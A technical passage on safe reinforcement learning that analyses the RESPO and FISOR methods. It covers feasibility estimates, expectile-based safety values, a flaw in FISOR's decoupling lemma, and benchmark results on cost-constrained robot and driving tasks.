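At λ = 5, the penalty is 5.1 for a state with p = 0.1, 6 for p = 0.5, 14 for p = 0.9 and 104 for p = 0.99. As p approaches 1, the penalty grows without limit and the policy ignores reward, as in the original split. At moderate risk, however, the blend changes the penalty little, and λ determines most of the trade-off.

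When outcomes are random and every policy carries some risk, V_c can never reach 0, so λ keeps rising until it reaches its cap or training ends. Ganai and colleagues prove convergence to a locally optimal policy, ordering the learning rates much as Yu and colleagues did. The estimate p approaches the safest policy's violation probability only as the cap on λ goes to infinity. In that limit, reward affects only the choice between policies with equally low expected cost, so it has no effect where each action carries a slightly different risk.

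Real training stays far from this limit. The paper gives a formula for a cap on λ large enough to put cost ahead of reward. For rewards of at most 1 per step, γ = 0.99 and an episode of 1,000 steps, the cap is at least 2.3 million, even if no outcome is rare and different costs always differ by at least 1. With any smaller λ, the policy may accept more risk in exchange for reward.

RESPO also discounts the recursion for p, to make it a contraction:

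$$p(s) \leftarrow \max\big\{\mathbb{1}_{h(s)>0},\ \gamma\,p(s')\big\}.$$

With discount factor γ, a violation that is certain to happen in k steps gives p = γ^k instead of 1. At γ = 0.99, a certain violation 100 steps away gives p of about 0.37, roughly the same as a 37% chance of a violation on the next step. The estimate therefore does not distinguish a distant violation from an unlikely one. The original split would give reward no weight when the violation is certain, but here reward keeps about 63% of its weight.

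### What the 2023 experiments showed

Ganai and colleagues compared RESPO with seven other safe methods on six simulated tasks, using five runs of 9 million steps for each. In CarGoal and PointButton, a robot moves past hazards to reach a goal or a series of buttons. BallRun is a race with a speed limit, DroneCircle has a drone fly in a circle inside a safety zone, and Reacher uses a robot arm. Their HalfCheetah task forbids the runner from going back past a certain point, unlike the speed-limit version on which Li and colleagues later retrained RAC.

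RESPO had the highest reward of the safe methods on CarGoal and HalfCheetah, with no violations on HalfCheetah. On BallRun and DroneCircle, it had almost no violations, and its reward was the highest or close to it. Whenever another safe method had a higher reward, it also had more violations. On PointButton, for example, RCRL's reward was slightly higher than RESPO's, but it had over three times as many violations. RCRL's reward and violations tended to be either both high or both low, depending on the task.

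These results favor RESPO as a whole over RCRL as implemented for the comparison. They don't isolate the effect of total cost, because RCRL used a neural network for its multiplier while RESPO used a single number. That choice can have a large effect. In another baseline with a network multiplier, which constrained total cost to zero, the average multiplier grew to nine times RESPO's, and Ganai and colleagues blame this for the baseline's cautious behavior. The results also don't isolate random environments. DroneCircle had 5% Gaussian noise added to its transitions, but the paper's definition of a "stochastic setting" also covers a predictable environment with a policy that chooses its actions at random.

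Ganai and colleagues address the first problem more directly with an ablation that kept RESPO's learned probability p but restored V_h in place of V_c. Reward remained fairly high, but violations were very large on the tasks they tested. They conclude that the agent entered infeasible states and had no incentive to leave.

That explanation is plausible, but the ablation also replaced V_c with V_h in feasible states, where V_h served as the constraint. The policies were random, which makes V_h unreliable, so the violations could have come from a weaker constraint in those states. Using V_c in one half of the objective and V_h in the other would separate these explanations. Another variant dropped p and constrained total cost to zero, which kept violations low but left almost no reward.

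In the 2026 reruns by Li and colleagues, Safe Score Matching had fewer violations than RESPO on both speed-limit tasks, even though it minimizes worst violation rather than total cost. Minimizing worst violation can therefore coincide with a low cost in practice, at least on tasks where an agent can recover by slowing down and its reward gives it a reason to keep moving. Neither task requires the agent to pass through a worse violation to recover, which is where minimizing total cost has its clearest advantage.

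### A sensitive learning rate

RESPO adds a fourth learning speed to the three in RCRL. The critics learn fastest, then the policy, then p, then the multiplier λ. The estimate p has to adapt more slowly than the policy because it learns from the current policy's behavior. Suppose the car is in a feasible state but its policy brakes badly. If p adapts at once, it rises towards 1 even though a better policy could avoid the violation. Slower learning gives the policy time to improve first, so p ends up closer to the unavoidable risk. But p also has to adapt faster than λ, because a low p in an infeasible state lets λ keep growing in response to violations that no policy can prevent.

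In the experiments, the learning rates started at 0.001 for the critics, 0.0003 for the policy, 0.0001 for p and 0.00005 for the multiplier. This leaves a narrow range for p's rate, because the policy's rate is only six times the multiplier's. All four rates decreased linearly to zero, so their ratios stayed constant and, as with RCRL, the experiments didn't meet the conditions of the convergence theorem.

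Ganai and colleagues also tested learning rates for p outside the window. Making p learn ten times faster or slower cut reward by about half and generally left violations unchanged. Another factor of ten in either direction reduced reward to almost nothing, and violations generally fell. They argue that when p learns too fast, it describes the current policy instead of the safest one, which the policy can exploit, and that when p learns too slowly, the multiplier explodes before p has identified the infeasible states. Even the smallest change they tried in each direction broke the required order, so the experiment supports the order but doesn't show how much p's learning rate can vary within it.

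### Risk that never ends

In tasks that continue indefinitely, the probability of a violation "at some step" can be 1 even when violations are rare. Suppose even the safest policy has a 0.1% chance of a violation at every step. The chance of at least one violation is 9.5% over 100 steps, 63% over 1,000 and more than 99.99% over 10,000. Over an infinite horizon, it is 1 from every state. Reward would then drop out of RESPO's formal objective in every state, although the agent satisfies the constraint at nearly every step.

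Fontanari and colleagues describe this problem when they discuss an earlier method, SQRL, which estimates the risk of eventual failure. They note that a discount avoids the saturation but turns the estimate into a discounted risk, which is no longer the probability of failure. The same holds for p in RESPO. With a constant risk q per step, the discounted recursion settles at

$$p = \frac{\gamma q}{1-\gamma(1-q)} .$$

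For q = 0.1%, this is 0.09 at γ = 0.99 and 0.50 at γ = 0.999. The weight on reward therefore falls from 91% to 50%, even though the environment and policy are the same. The discount keeps the blend usable here, and it also determines how cautious the agent is.

Fontanari and colleagues avoid the problem by ending the episode when the agent reaches the target or breaks the rule. They estimate the probability that it reaches the target first. The estimate is 0 in a violating state, 1 in the target, and elsewhere the undiscounted average of the estimates for the next states. If an agent needs 100 steps to reach the target and has a 0.1% risk of a violation at each step, its chance of success is about 90%, regardless of what might happen after it arrives.

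They report that the resulting sets were less conservative and more accurate than worst-case sets when the disturbances were random, on systems up to a simulated one-legged hopper. The method evaluates a given policy rather than training one, so it could replace p in a split objective but not the whole of RESPO. It assumes that every path eventually ends in either the target or a violation. A car parked behind the line forever does neither, so its estimate would be undetermined, for the same reason that the undiscounted safety recursion fails in that case.

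Other recent work limits the horizon instead. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) seeks a policy whose whole trajectory over a fixed number of steps is safe with high probability. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise considers requiring the agent to stay in the safe set over the whole horizon with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user sets δ. A state could then count as feasible if some policy meets the requirement from there, which would restore a yes-or-no split. With δ = 0.1, a state with a 0.1% risk per step would be feasible for a horizon of 100 steps but not for 200, where the total risk is 18%.

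*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that a limit on cumulative cost can imply a limit on the probability of violation without being equivalent to it. Suppose the cost is the number of violating steps in an episode. If its expected value is at most 0.01, the chance of any violation is at most 1%. But a policy that breaks the rule for ten steps in one episode out of every 100 also has a 1% chance of violation, and its expected cost is 0.1. The cost limit would reject this policy even though it meets the probability limit.

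## Learning the split objective from a fixed dataset

An agent that learns from a fixed dataset can't correct a wrong estimate for an untried action, and the safety recursion spreads the error. Suppose every recorded driver in some state braked, with Q_h values between −2 and 4, and the network estimates −9 for a swerve that nobody tried. The minimum over actions gives the state a value of −9, which the recursion carries back to earlier states.

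Offline methods usually keep the learned policy close to the behavior policy π_β by capping the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The divergence is infinite if the learned policy takes an action that the behavior policy never takes. This third requirement can conflict with both safety and reward. If most recorded drivers braked too late, a policy that stays close to them will also brake too late. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the conflict with reward using a dataset in which 97% of the steps come from a cautious controller with an average reward of 16, and 3% are bolder actions worth 21. Pure imitation earns about 16, and the offline methods earn only 17 to 18 because they stay near the data.

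The designer also can't easily check the result, because measuring a learned policy's true value usually requires the interaction that the offline setting forbids (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*). *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that this difficulty is largely why policies trained with offline safe RL tend to be either unsafe or overly conservative.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether an online method, RCRL, could also meet the third demand. They added a term that penalizes the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one, and they tuned the modified method carefully. On eight simulated robot tasks, its average return was slightly below that of the worst recorded trajectory, and its average cost was 17 times the limit. The cost of their own method, FISOR, was a tenth of the limit on the same tasks.

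A comparison is weak evidence when the inventors of one method tune its rival, but there is a plausible reason for RCRL's failure. In RCRL, the critics, the policy and the multiplier all learn from one another. If a critic overrates an action missing from the dataset, the policy moves towards that action, and the critics then have to evaluate a policy that is even further from the data. FISOR avoids this loop by learning the safety values first, then the reward values and finally the policy. Neither set of values depends on the policy.

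### The safest recorded action

The safety stage needs the lowest Q_h among the actions that the behavior policy takes in a state, but the behavior policy is unknown. FISOR estimates this minimum with *reversed expectile regression*, which fits V_h to the recorded values of Q_h using a lopsided squared error:

$$L(u) = \big|\tau - \mathbb{1}_{u>0}\big|\,u^2, \qquad u = Q_h(s,a) - V_h(s).$$

Zheng and colleagues set τ to 0.9. Recorded actions that are safer than the current V_h then get a weight of 0.9, and more dangerous ones get 0.1, so V_h settles near the value of the safest recorded actions.

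Suppose four drivers reached the point 12 m from the line at 10 m/s. One braked fully at once, and the others held their speed for one, two or three steps of 0.2 seconds before braking. If each manoeuvre counts as a single action, the Q_h values are −2, 0, 2 and 4. Ordinary regression would return their average, +1, and mark the state as infeasible even though one driver stopped with 2 m to spare. The lopsided error is lowest where the weighted differences cancel:

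$$0.9(-2-V) + 0.1\big[(0-V)+(2-V)+(4-V)\big] = 0, \qquad V = -1 .$$

This estimate has the right sign but is still above the true minimum of −2. At τ = 0.99 it would be about −1.9. Raising τ further brings it closer to the minimum but makes it depend more on the single lowest Q_h, which may be an error.

FISOR then uses V_h(s′) in the discounted safety recursion instead of searching over actions, so it never evaluates an action missing from the dataset. Exactly the same state rarely appears twice in the data, so in practice the network pools actions from similar states.

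The method can only identify feasible states that the data support. If all four drivers had held their speed for at least two steps, the method would mark the state as infeasible, even though full braking would have kept the car behind the line.

The benchmark datasets record cost but not h, so Zheng and colleagues set h to −1 where the cost is zero and to 25 where it is positive. They found that the method worked best when the average predicted V_h was near zero, and they chose 25 on that basis. Choosing the value this way doesn't require running the policy.

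The large violation value makes discounting less harmful, but it also makes the regression more conservative. At γ = 0.99, an unavoidable violation keeps the exact V_h positive from up to 324 steps away, compared with 68 steps for a violation of size 1. For the regression, suppose that τ = 0.9 and that one of four recorded actions is safe while the other three lead straight into a violation. The values are then roughly −1, 25, 25 and 25, and V_h comes out at 5.5, far from the true minimum of −1. Three of the four actions have to be safe before V_h falls below zero.

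### From values to weights

FISOR learns the reward values with implicit Q-learning, an offline method by Kostrikov and colleagues (2022). This step mirrors the safety stage. It gives more weight to recorded actions whose Q_r is above the current estimate of V_r, so V_r settles near the highest recorded Q_r. If the car earns 1 point for each step at full speed, the four manoeuvres have Q_r values of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and V_r is 2.5. The *advantage* A_r = Q_r − V_r measures how much better an action is than this reference value, and A_h = Q_h − V_h measures how much more dangerous it is than the reference value V_h.

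The final stage reweights the recorded actions. The target policy is

$$\pi^*(a\mid s) \propto \pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,w(s,a),$$

$$w(s,a) = \begin{cases} e^{\alpha_1 A_r(s,a)} & V_h(s)\le 0,\ Q_h(s,a)\le 0,\\ 0 & V_h(s)\le 0,\ Q_h(s,a)>0,\\ e^{-\alpha_2 A_h(s,a)} & V_h(s)>0 . \end{cases}$$

The exponentials follow from the cap on the divergence. Among all policies within a given divergence of π_β, the one with the highest average advantage is obtained by multiplying each action's probability under π_β by an exponential of its advantage. Larger values of α₁ and α₂ let the policy depart further from the data, and Zheng and colleagues set them to 3 and 5. An action that the behavior policy never takes keeps a probability of 0, because the reweighting only multiplies existing probabilities.

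With these settings, the four manoeuvres have the following weights when the car is 12 m from the line, which is a feasible state, and when it is 8 m away, which is an infeasible one:

| Steps at full speed | Q_h at 12 m | A_r at 12 m | Weight at 12 m | Q_h at 8 m | A_h at 8 m | Weight at 8 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −2.5 | 0.0006 | 2 | −1 | 148 |
| 1 | 0 | −1.5 | 0.011 | 4 | 1 | 0.007 |
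| 2 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0.0000003 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 8 | 5 | about 10⁻¹¹ |

If the four manoeuvres are equally common in the data, the policy at 12 m holds its speed for one step about 95% of the time and otherwise brakes at once. At 8 m, where reward has no effect on the weights, it almost always brakes at once.

The two permitted manoeuvres at 12 m have small weights because V_r also reflects the two forbidden ones. This doesn't change the target policy, which depends only on the ratios within each state, but it does affect training when one network has to fit all states. At 60 m, where all four manoeuvres are permitted, the best one has a weight of 4.5, about 400 times the largest weight at 12 m. Training therefore gives little weight to feasible states where the constraint rules out the most rewarding actions, although these are the states where the constraint affects the task.

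Keswani and colleagues raise the related objection that exponential weights magnify errors in the estimated advantages, so a few recorded steps can dominate the update. Zheng and colleagues cap the weights at 100 in feasible states and 150 in infeasible ones. The cap limits this effect, but Keswani and colleagues note that it also removes the distinction between actions whose weights reach it.

FISOR fits the target policy with a diffusion model. During training, it adds random noise to a recorded action, and a network learns to predict that noise from the state and the noisy action. To generate an action, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in five steps. Zheng and colleagues multiply the prediction error for each recorded action by its weight w, and they prove that a network with unlimited capacity and data would then sample exactly from π*. With this weighting, FISOR doesn't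 need the separate network that earlier guided diffusion methods trained to steer the removal of noise.

When the trained policy acts, FISOR draws 16 candidate actions and executes the one with the lowest Q_h. This precaution partly undoes the reward weighting. In the example at 12 m, braking at once has a probability of 5%, but there is a 54% chance that at least one of the 16 candidates is to brake at once, and FISOR then always executes it because it has the lowest Q_h. This effect should be smaller with the labels −1 and 25 than with distances in metres, because the labels give all actions that avoid violations for good the same exact Q_h.

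### A flaw in the decoupling lemma

Training in separate stages works only if the reward values from the second stage rank actions correctly for a policy that must also satisfy the constraint. Zheng and colleagues justify staged training with a three-part lemma. According to the lemma, a policy that maximizes the optimal advantage A_r\* in each state maximizes expected return, one that minimizes A_h\* minimizes the worst violation, and one that takes only actions with Q_h\* ≤ 0 satisfies the constraint from every feasible state. The two safety claims hold for exact values and deterministic outcomes. The claim about return holds for an unconstrained policy, but FISOR applies it to a policy restricted to safe actions.

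Suppose an agent can first go left (L) or right (R). L leads to a junction where it can drive through a hazard for 10 points or stop safely for 0. R leads safely to 6 points. Rewards are undiscounted. Both first steps have Q_h\* ≤ 0, because the agent can still stop safely after L.

The optimal reward value Q_r\* ignores the constraint, so it is 10 for L and 6 for R. Their advantages are 0 and −4, so an agent that follows FISOR's rule goes left. At the junction, entering the hazard has a positive Q_h\*, so the agent may not do it. The agent stops and gets no reward, while the best policy that satisfies the constraint goes right and gets 6. With α₁ = 3, FISOR's weight for L is about 163,000 times its weight for R, so randomness in the policy would hardly ever correct the choice. The agent makes the same mistake as the delivery car whose task policy ignored the constraint.

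The proof starts from a correct identity. The return of any policy π equals the best unconstrained return plus the advantages that π collects along its own path:

$$J(\pi) = J(\pi_r^*) + \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi,\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_r^*(s,a)\big],$$

where J is the expected return, π_r\* the best unconstrained policy, and d^π describes how often π visits each state. For the policy that goes left, this gives 10 + 0 − 10 = 0. For the one that goes right, it gives 10 − 4 = 6. The error comes in the next step, where the proof infers that a policy with the highest advantage in each state also has the highest total. Without a constraint, this is true because some action has an advantage of 0 in every state, so a policy can collect 0 all along its path and no total is higher. Under a constraint, the best permitted advantage may be 0 in one state and −10 in the next. The choice in the first state then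 determines whether the agent ever has to accept the −10.

The mistake reduces reward but does not affect safety, at least when the values are exact. When the values are learned, it may also affect safety indirectly, because it draws the agent towards places where the highest reward lies beyond a hazard. A small error in Q_h is more likely to cause a violation there than on the way to the safe reward.

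How often this happens depends on the data. If no recorded trajectory passes through the hazard, implicit Q-learning never finds the 10 points, values L at 0 and ranks R first. But methods trained on data without violations tend to treat all states as equally safe and miss those that are safe but infeasible, as Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*. Recorded violations therefore help the safety stage, but the high-reward ones mislead the reward stage.

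### Reward values that respect the constraint

FISOR could easily fix this flaw while keeping the stages separate. It learns Q_h before the reward values, so in feasible states it could train V_r only on recorded actions with Q_h ≤ 0. The junction and L would then both be worth 0, and the agent would go right. In feasible states, this solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with fewer actions, which is what the hard constraint requires. However, errors in Q_h would then affect the reward values. If the safety stage wrongly ruled out a safe action, the reward stage would undervalue every state that leads to it.

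The example with L and R is an independent analysis, not a published objection to FISOR. Several works use reward values that at least partly avoid the problem. Wang and Zhang describe a 2026 offline method by Choudhury and colleagues that stops the reward critic from using next-state values across unsafe transitions. In the example, this would keep the 10 points beyond the hazard from raising the value of L.

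*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) makes both the reward and the cost estimates pessimistic for actions that a generative model produces. This pessimism would help here only if it also covered the hazard crossing in the dataset. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) pretrains its reward critic with implicit Q-learning but continues to update it together with the policy, so the critic's estimates can reflect what the constrained policy will do. However, the method uses a cost budget and brings back the dependence between critic and policy that FISOR was designed to remove.

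Safe Score Matching, the online method of Li and colleagues, also uses the reward value of the current policy. Once that policy no longer enters the hazard, it receives no reward after L, so its reward value is higher for R. Li and colleagues also describe the split more carefully, as two targets for a single policy update with the critics held fixed, not as an exact decomposition of the whole control problem.

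Older theoretical work offers two other remedies. *Assured RL* (2020) assigns a value of minus infinity to infeasible state-action pairs, so the value function accounts for the constraint. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that there is always a finite penalty for failure that gives a value function both safe and optimal for the task. In the example, any penalty above 4 points makes R the better first action, and a penalty above 10 also makes stopping the best choice at the junction. The minimum penalty is often impossible to compute, but in theory larger penalties don't harm optimality.

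Keswani and colleagues still train their reward critic separately with implicit Q-learning, so its values have the same flaw. Zheng and colleagues didn't test a reward value restricted to permitted actions, so the flaw may have greatly reduced FISOR's return on some tasks or made no difference on any.

### Results on 26 tasks

In January 2024, Zheng and colleagues published results on 26 tasks from DSRL, the standard collection of datasets and tasks for safe offline reinforcement learning. Nine come from Safety-Gymnasium, where simulated cars avoid hazards and simulated runners and swimmers keep to speed limits. Eight come from Bullet-Safety-Gym, where balls, cars, drones and four-legged robots move along corridors or circles. The other nine are driving tasks from MetaDrive. The researchers trained each method with three random seeds and averaged results over 20 test episodes per seed.

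DSRL rescales reward so that 0 is the lowest return in the dataset and 1 is the highest. Zheng and colleagues normalize cost using limits of 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the other suites, and a method passes a task if its normalized cost is at most 1.

They compared FISOR with six baselines. BC imitates the whole dataset. CDT is a sequence model that takes a desired return and cost as inputs, and BCQ-Lag uses a multiplier with a cost budget. CPQ treats unrecorded actions as unsafe, COptiDICE adjusts how often the policy visits each combination of state and action, and TREBI uses a diffusion model to generate safe trajectories. The averages for each suite were:

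| Method | Safety-Gymnasium reward | Safety-Gymnasium cost | Bullet reward | Bullet cost | MetaDrive reward | MetaDrive cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 0.35 | 6.05 | 0.72 | 10.58 | 0.40 | 3.21 |
| CDT | 0.50 | 4.31 | 0.63 | 2.09 | 0.25 | 1.45 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.38 | 11.38 | 0.71 | 10.63 | 0.59 | 7.48 |
| CPQ | 0.02 | 10.58 | 0.32 | 5.28 | −0.06 | 0.24 |
| COptiDICE | 0.29 | 5.94 | 0.55 | 7.64 | 0.63 | 10.26 |
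| TREBI | 0.28 | 1.36 | 0.56 | 2.45 | 0.13 | 3.18 |
| FISOR | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.25 |

FISOR was the only method that stayed within the limit on all 26 tasks. On 20 of those tasks, it had the highest reward of the methods that stayed within the limit.

The evidence that FISOR earns higher returns than these baselines is much weaker than the evidence that it is safer. On seven of the 20 tasks that FISOR won, no other method passed. On another eight, the only other method that passed was CPQ, whose reward there never exceeded 0.08. Some of FISOR's winning rewards were also close to zero. It earned −0.02 on CarButton1, where a car must press buttons while avoiding hazards, and −0.04 on the swimming task, both below the worst return in the data. On the six tasks that FISOR lost, another method passed with a clearly higher reward. For example, CDT earned 0.58 on DroneRun, while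 FISOR earned 0.30.

### What a normalized cost below 1 permits

Zheng and colleagues train FISOR for zero violations, but the benchmark allows some. On CarPush2, where a car pushes an object past hazards, FISOR counted as safe with a normalized cost of 0.89, which at a limit of 10 is an average total cost of about 8.9 per episode. If each violating step has a cost of 1, the car violated the constraint in nearly nine steps of an average episode.

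Only seven of the 26 tasks had a normalized cost of 0.00, and because of rounding, even 0.00 doesn't prove that there were no violations. With 60 test episodes and a limit of 5, a single violation of cost 1 gives a normalized cost of about 0.003, which the table shows as 0.00. Even if all 60 episodes were free of violations, a policy that commits a violation in 4% of episodes would get through 60 without one about one time in 12.

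The pass or fail result can also hide differences between seeds, since the main table gives averages with no measure of spread. On CarPush2 and CarGoal1, FISOR's average was within 20% of the limit, so individual seeds may have exceeded it.

A later comparison suggests that FISOR's margins are less stable than the averages imply. Wang and Zhang report results for FISOR on the 17 Bullet and MetaDrive tasks with a cost limit of 10 throughout, twice the original limit. FISOR stayed within the limit on 16 tasks, partly because the limit was higher. It exceeded the limit on an easy road with dense traffic, where its normalized cost was 1.26, or about 12.6 per episode. This is ten times the 1.25 implied by the original results. The average cost per episode was about 1.7 for Bullet and 3.8 for MetaDrive, compared with 0.5 and 1.25 in the original table.

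### Training without the infeasible half

When Zheng and colleagues retrained FISOR without the infeasible half of its objective, the normalized cost on CarButton1 rose from 0.26 to 4.61, or from about 2.6 to 46 per episode. It rose from 0.58 to 6.53 on CarButton2, a harder version, and from 0.33 to 5.46 on CarGoal2. The smallest increase was on CarPush1, from 0.28 to 0.86. They conclude that the policy needs to learn recovery in infeasible states.

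The experiment shows that training in infeasible states matters, but not that minimizing violation there is the reason. The reduced version gives every recorded step in those states a weight of zero, which removes it from the policy's training. The network's actions in those states then depend on what it learned in feasible states, where drivers had no reason to brake hard. A version that gave all recorded actions in infeasible states a weight of 1, and so imitated them, would test whether imitation alone is enough.

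FISOR's labels weaken its infeasible objective. In a state that already breaks the rule, h is 25, its highest possible value, so the recursion gives every action a Q_h of exactly 25. Every advantage is then 0 and every weight is 1. With exact values, FISOR therefore just imitates the data during a violation, whether the recorded drivers reversed or drove on.

Before a violation, Q_h still depends on how soon the violation comes, because of the discount, but the labels no longer make it depend on how deep the overshoot is. In the earlier example of the car at 8 m and 10 m/s, with steps of 0.1 seconds, the car crosses the line after 12 steps if it brakes at once and after 10 if it first holds its speed for 0.2 seconds. The Q_h values are about 22.0 and 22.5 respectively, so braking at once gets roughly ten times the weight. The policy still brakes because braking delays the crossing, not because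 it reduces the overshoot. Any tendency to return to the feasible set after a violation has to come from the recorded behavior or from errors in the learned values.

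## What happens when a state is classified wrongly

FISOR, the offline method of Zheng and colleagues, uses the sign of the learned V_h to select which of its two objectives applies to a state. A large error in V_h can do little harm if the sign is still correct, but if the sign is wrong, the policy is trained on the wrong objective for that state.

Suppose the car is 8 m from the line and moving at 10 m/s, where it will overshoot by at least 2 m even if it brakes at once. If every estimate of Q_h is 4.5 m too low, the estimate is −2.5 m for braking at once and −0.5 m for holding speed for one 0.2-second step. Both actions appear permissible, and holding speed earns more reward, so the car overshoots by 4 m instead of 2 m.

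The same error also harms cars that start in feasible states. If the estimates are 1 m too low everywhere, a car that starts 60 m away may stop 1 m past the line. When h is a distance, the size of the error limits the damage. FISOR's benchmark labels, −1 for a safe state and 25 for a violation, set no such limit because they don't measure how deep a violation is.

The opposite error marks a feasible state as infeasible, and the policy then ignores reward. If h is a distance, even a car far from the line would brake immediately and stay stopped. With FISOR's labels, the exact Q_h is the same for all actions that permanently avoid violations, so the policy imitates whichever of these the recorded drivers took, regardless of reward. This error mainly reduces reward, though it can also reduce safety.

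In a third case, FISOR marks a state as feasible although every action recorded there has a positive Q_h. All the weights are then zero, so the state doesn't contribute to the policy's training. This couldn't happen if V_h were exactly the lowest recorded Q_h, but separate networks estimate V_h and Q_h, and in a continuous problem most states have only one recorded action. Suppose one driver started from 12 m and crossed the line, while drivers who started from 11.9 m and 12.1 m braked in time. The neighbouring states make V_h negative at 12 m, although the only action recorded there has a positive Q_h.

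Dropping that action is correct, and the policy will probably act much as it does in neighboring states. The danger arises when V_h is wrongly negative across a whole region, because then no action in the region has any weight and the policy's behavior there depends on what the network learned elsewhere.

### From −0.1 to +0.1

Suppose that recorded drivers in some state braked and coasted equally often, that coasting earns one more point, and that its Q_h is 0.1 higher. The table shows what FISOR's weights imply as the same error shifts all the safety estimates upwards:

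| Estimated V_h | Q_h of braking | Q_h of coasting | What decides | Chance of coasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | −0.11 | −0.01 | reward | 95% |
| −0.05 | −0.06 | +0.04 | the ban on positive Q_h | 0% |
| +0.10 | +0.09 | +0.19 | lower Q_h | 38% |

At −0.10, both actions are permissible and the policy almost always coasts. At +0.10, reward has no influence, so the policy has a 38% chance of coasting and would have the same chance even if coasting earned 100 more points.

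The middle row shows why wrongly labeling a state infeasible doesn't always make the policy more cautious. At −0.05 the policy may not coast at all, but at +0.10 it coasts more than a third of the time, although the state looks more dangerous. Above zero, coasting is no longer banned, and the policy only prefers the action with the lower Q_h. That preference is weak when the two Q_h values are close. FISOR reduces this effect by selecting the candidate action with the lowest Q_h as its final step.

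Some split methods avoid this jump. RCRL, the online method of Yu and colleagues, changes each state's multiplier gradually, and RESPO blends the two objectives according to an estimated probability. A small error in the multiplier or the probability therefore changes the balance between the objectives only slightly. Safe Score Matching does have the jump, because it switches objectives according to a sign, as FISOR does.

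Estimates between the extremes are common. Keswani and colleagues, whose method FOCAL uses the same labels as FISOR, recorded V_h at every state their policy visited in 20 episodes. Under these labels, the exact value of every feasible state is −1. On a speed-limit task with Hopper, a one-legged simulated runner, 10.7% of the estimates were at or below −1, 50.1% were between −1 and −0.1, and 39.2% were at −0.1 or higher. On DroneRun, the corresponding shares were 38.6%, 39.2% and 22.2%.

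The labels are 26 units apart, but the feasible side covers only one of those units, so an error of less than 4% of the range can move a perfectly safe state to the boundary.

### How often the sign is wrong

Keswani and colleagues also measured both kinds of error directly. For each executed action, they compared the sign of Q_h with what happened in the rest of the episode:

| Task | Marked feasible, among steps with a violation to come | Marked infeasible, among steps with none to come |
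|---|---|---|
| DroneRun | 25.7% | 32.4% |
| AntCircle | 22.1% | 31.2% |
| CarCircle | 12.5% | 21.9% |
| SwimmerVelocity | no violations | 20.3% |
| AntVelocity | no violations | 9.2% |

FOCAL draws 16 candidate actions and executes one with a positive Q_h only if all 16 have a positive Q_h. The right-hand column therefore shows that, on DroneRun, the safety critic rejected every candidate at about a third of the steps that were not followed by a violation.

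Hindsight is an imperfect standard because it depends on what the policy did later. If the policy makes a mistake 50 steps after the car was in a feasible state, the test counts the correct "feasible" label as an error, so the left-hand column may overstate how often the critic was wrong. The right-hand column may overstate it too, because an episode can end before an unavoidable violation occurs, and the test then counts a correct "infeasible" label as an error.

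The CarCircle figures also fit poorly with FOCAL's main results. Together with the reported precision of 97%, they imply that about 16% of the 6,000 steps were followed by a violation in the same episode. If the steps came from 20 episodes of 300 steps, at least four episodes contained a violation, yet the main results list a cost of 0.00 for the task. The two sets of figures probably come from different evaluations.

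### Where the errors come from

One source of error is that the trained policy may visit states outside the data. Zheng and colleagues give this as a reason why FISOR still produces some constraint violations, since training can enforce the constraint only in recorded states. They add that limited data yield only near-optimal values even where the data are dense.

The amount of data seems to matter less than one might expect. In one test with datasets cut to a tenth, the rival methods failed, while FISOR stayed within the cost limit with slightly more violations than before. Keswani and colleagues retrained FISOR on half and on a quarter of the recorded trajectories for four tasks. On AntRun, its normalized cost rose from 0.03 with all the data to 0.22 with half and 0.67 with a quarter, but on the other three tasks it never exceeded 0.07.

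FISOR deliberately accepts a higher chance of wrongly labeling a state infeasible to lower the chance of wrongly labeling one feasible. It does this by training two networks for Q_h and using the higher of their estimates.

The cost signal is another source of misclassification. The benchmark datasets don't record h, so each method builds a safety signal from the costs. FISOR and FOCAL use two fixed values, −1 and 25. Xue and colleagues also use two fixed values, but apply them to costs from a stricter rule. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* doesn't use h and scores each recorded action by the largest discounted cost that follows it. Wang and Zhang record only whether the next state belongs to the current estimate of the feasible set.

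A two-valued h gives a car 0.1 m from the line the same label as one 60 m away. The network can't learn from the labels that a violation is getting closer, only from violations later on the path. The value chosen for a violation, M, also decides which kind of error is more common. The next table assumes FISOR's expectile setting of τ = 0.9, a discount of 0.99, and unsafe actions that lead straight into a violation:

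| M | Share of recorded actions that must be safe for V_h to be negative | Furthest unavoidable violation that keeps the exact V_h positive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 68 steps |
| 5 | 36% | 178 steps |
| 25 | 74% | 324 steps |
| 100 | 92% | 459 steps |

A larger M counteracts the bias from discounting, so fewer infeasible states are misclassified as feasible. But it also lets a few bad drivers cause a state to be classified as infeasible, even if the others stay safe. At M = 25, a state counts as infeasible even when half the drivers stayed safe permanently.

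Zheng and colleagues chose M = 25 by checking that the average predicted V_h was near zero, but this check doesn't measure either kind of misclassification. They used M = 1 when they adapted FISOR to imitate expert drivers without a reward signal.

Raising τ to 0.99 would lower the 74% to 20% and leave the last column unchanged, but increase reliance on a single low Q_h. In a small navigation task, Zheng and colleagues found that lower values of τ shrank the learned feasible set. They consider this acceptable because a smaller set should favor safety.

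The opposite problem occurs when the data contains few recorded violations, since the safety critic has little evidence of danger. Keswani and colleagues tested a mild version by training FOCAL on only the 20% of trajectories with the lowest cost. The policy's cost stayed at 0.00 on three speed-limit tasks, but its return fell from 0.81 to 0.46 on AntVelocity and from 0.83 to 0.27 on Hopper, and barely changed on HalfCheetah. The retained trajectories had average costs of 10 to 19 per episode, so the critic still had violations to learn from. Less than 3% of the trajectories in these datasets had no cost, which was too few to train on alone.

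### A value that is never negative

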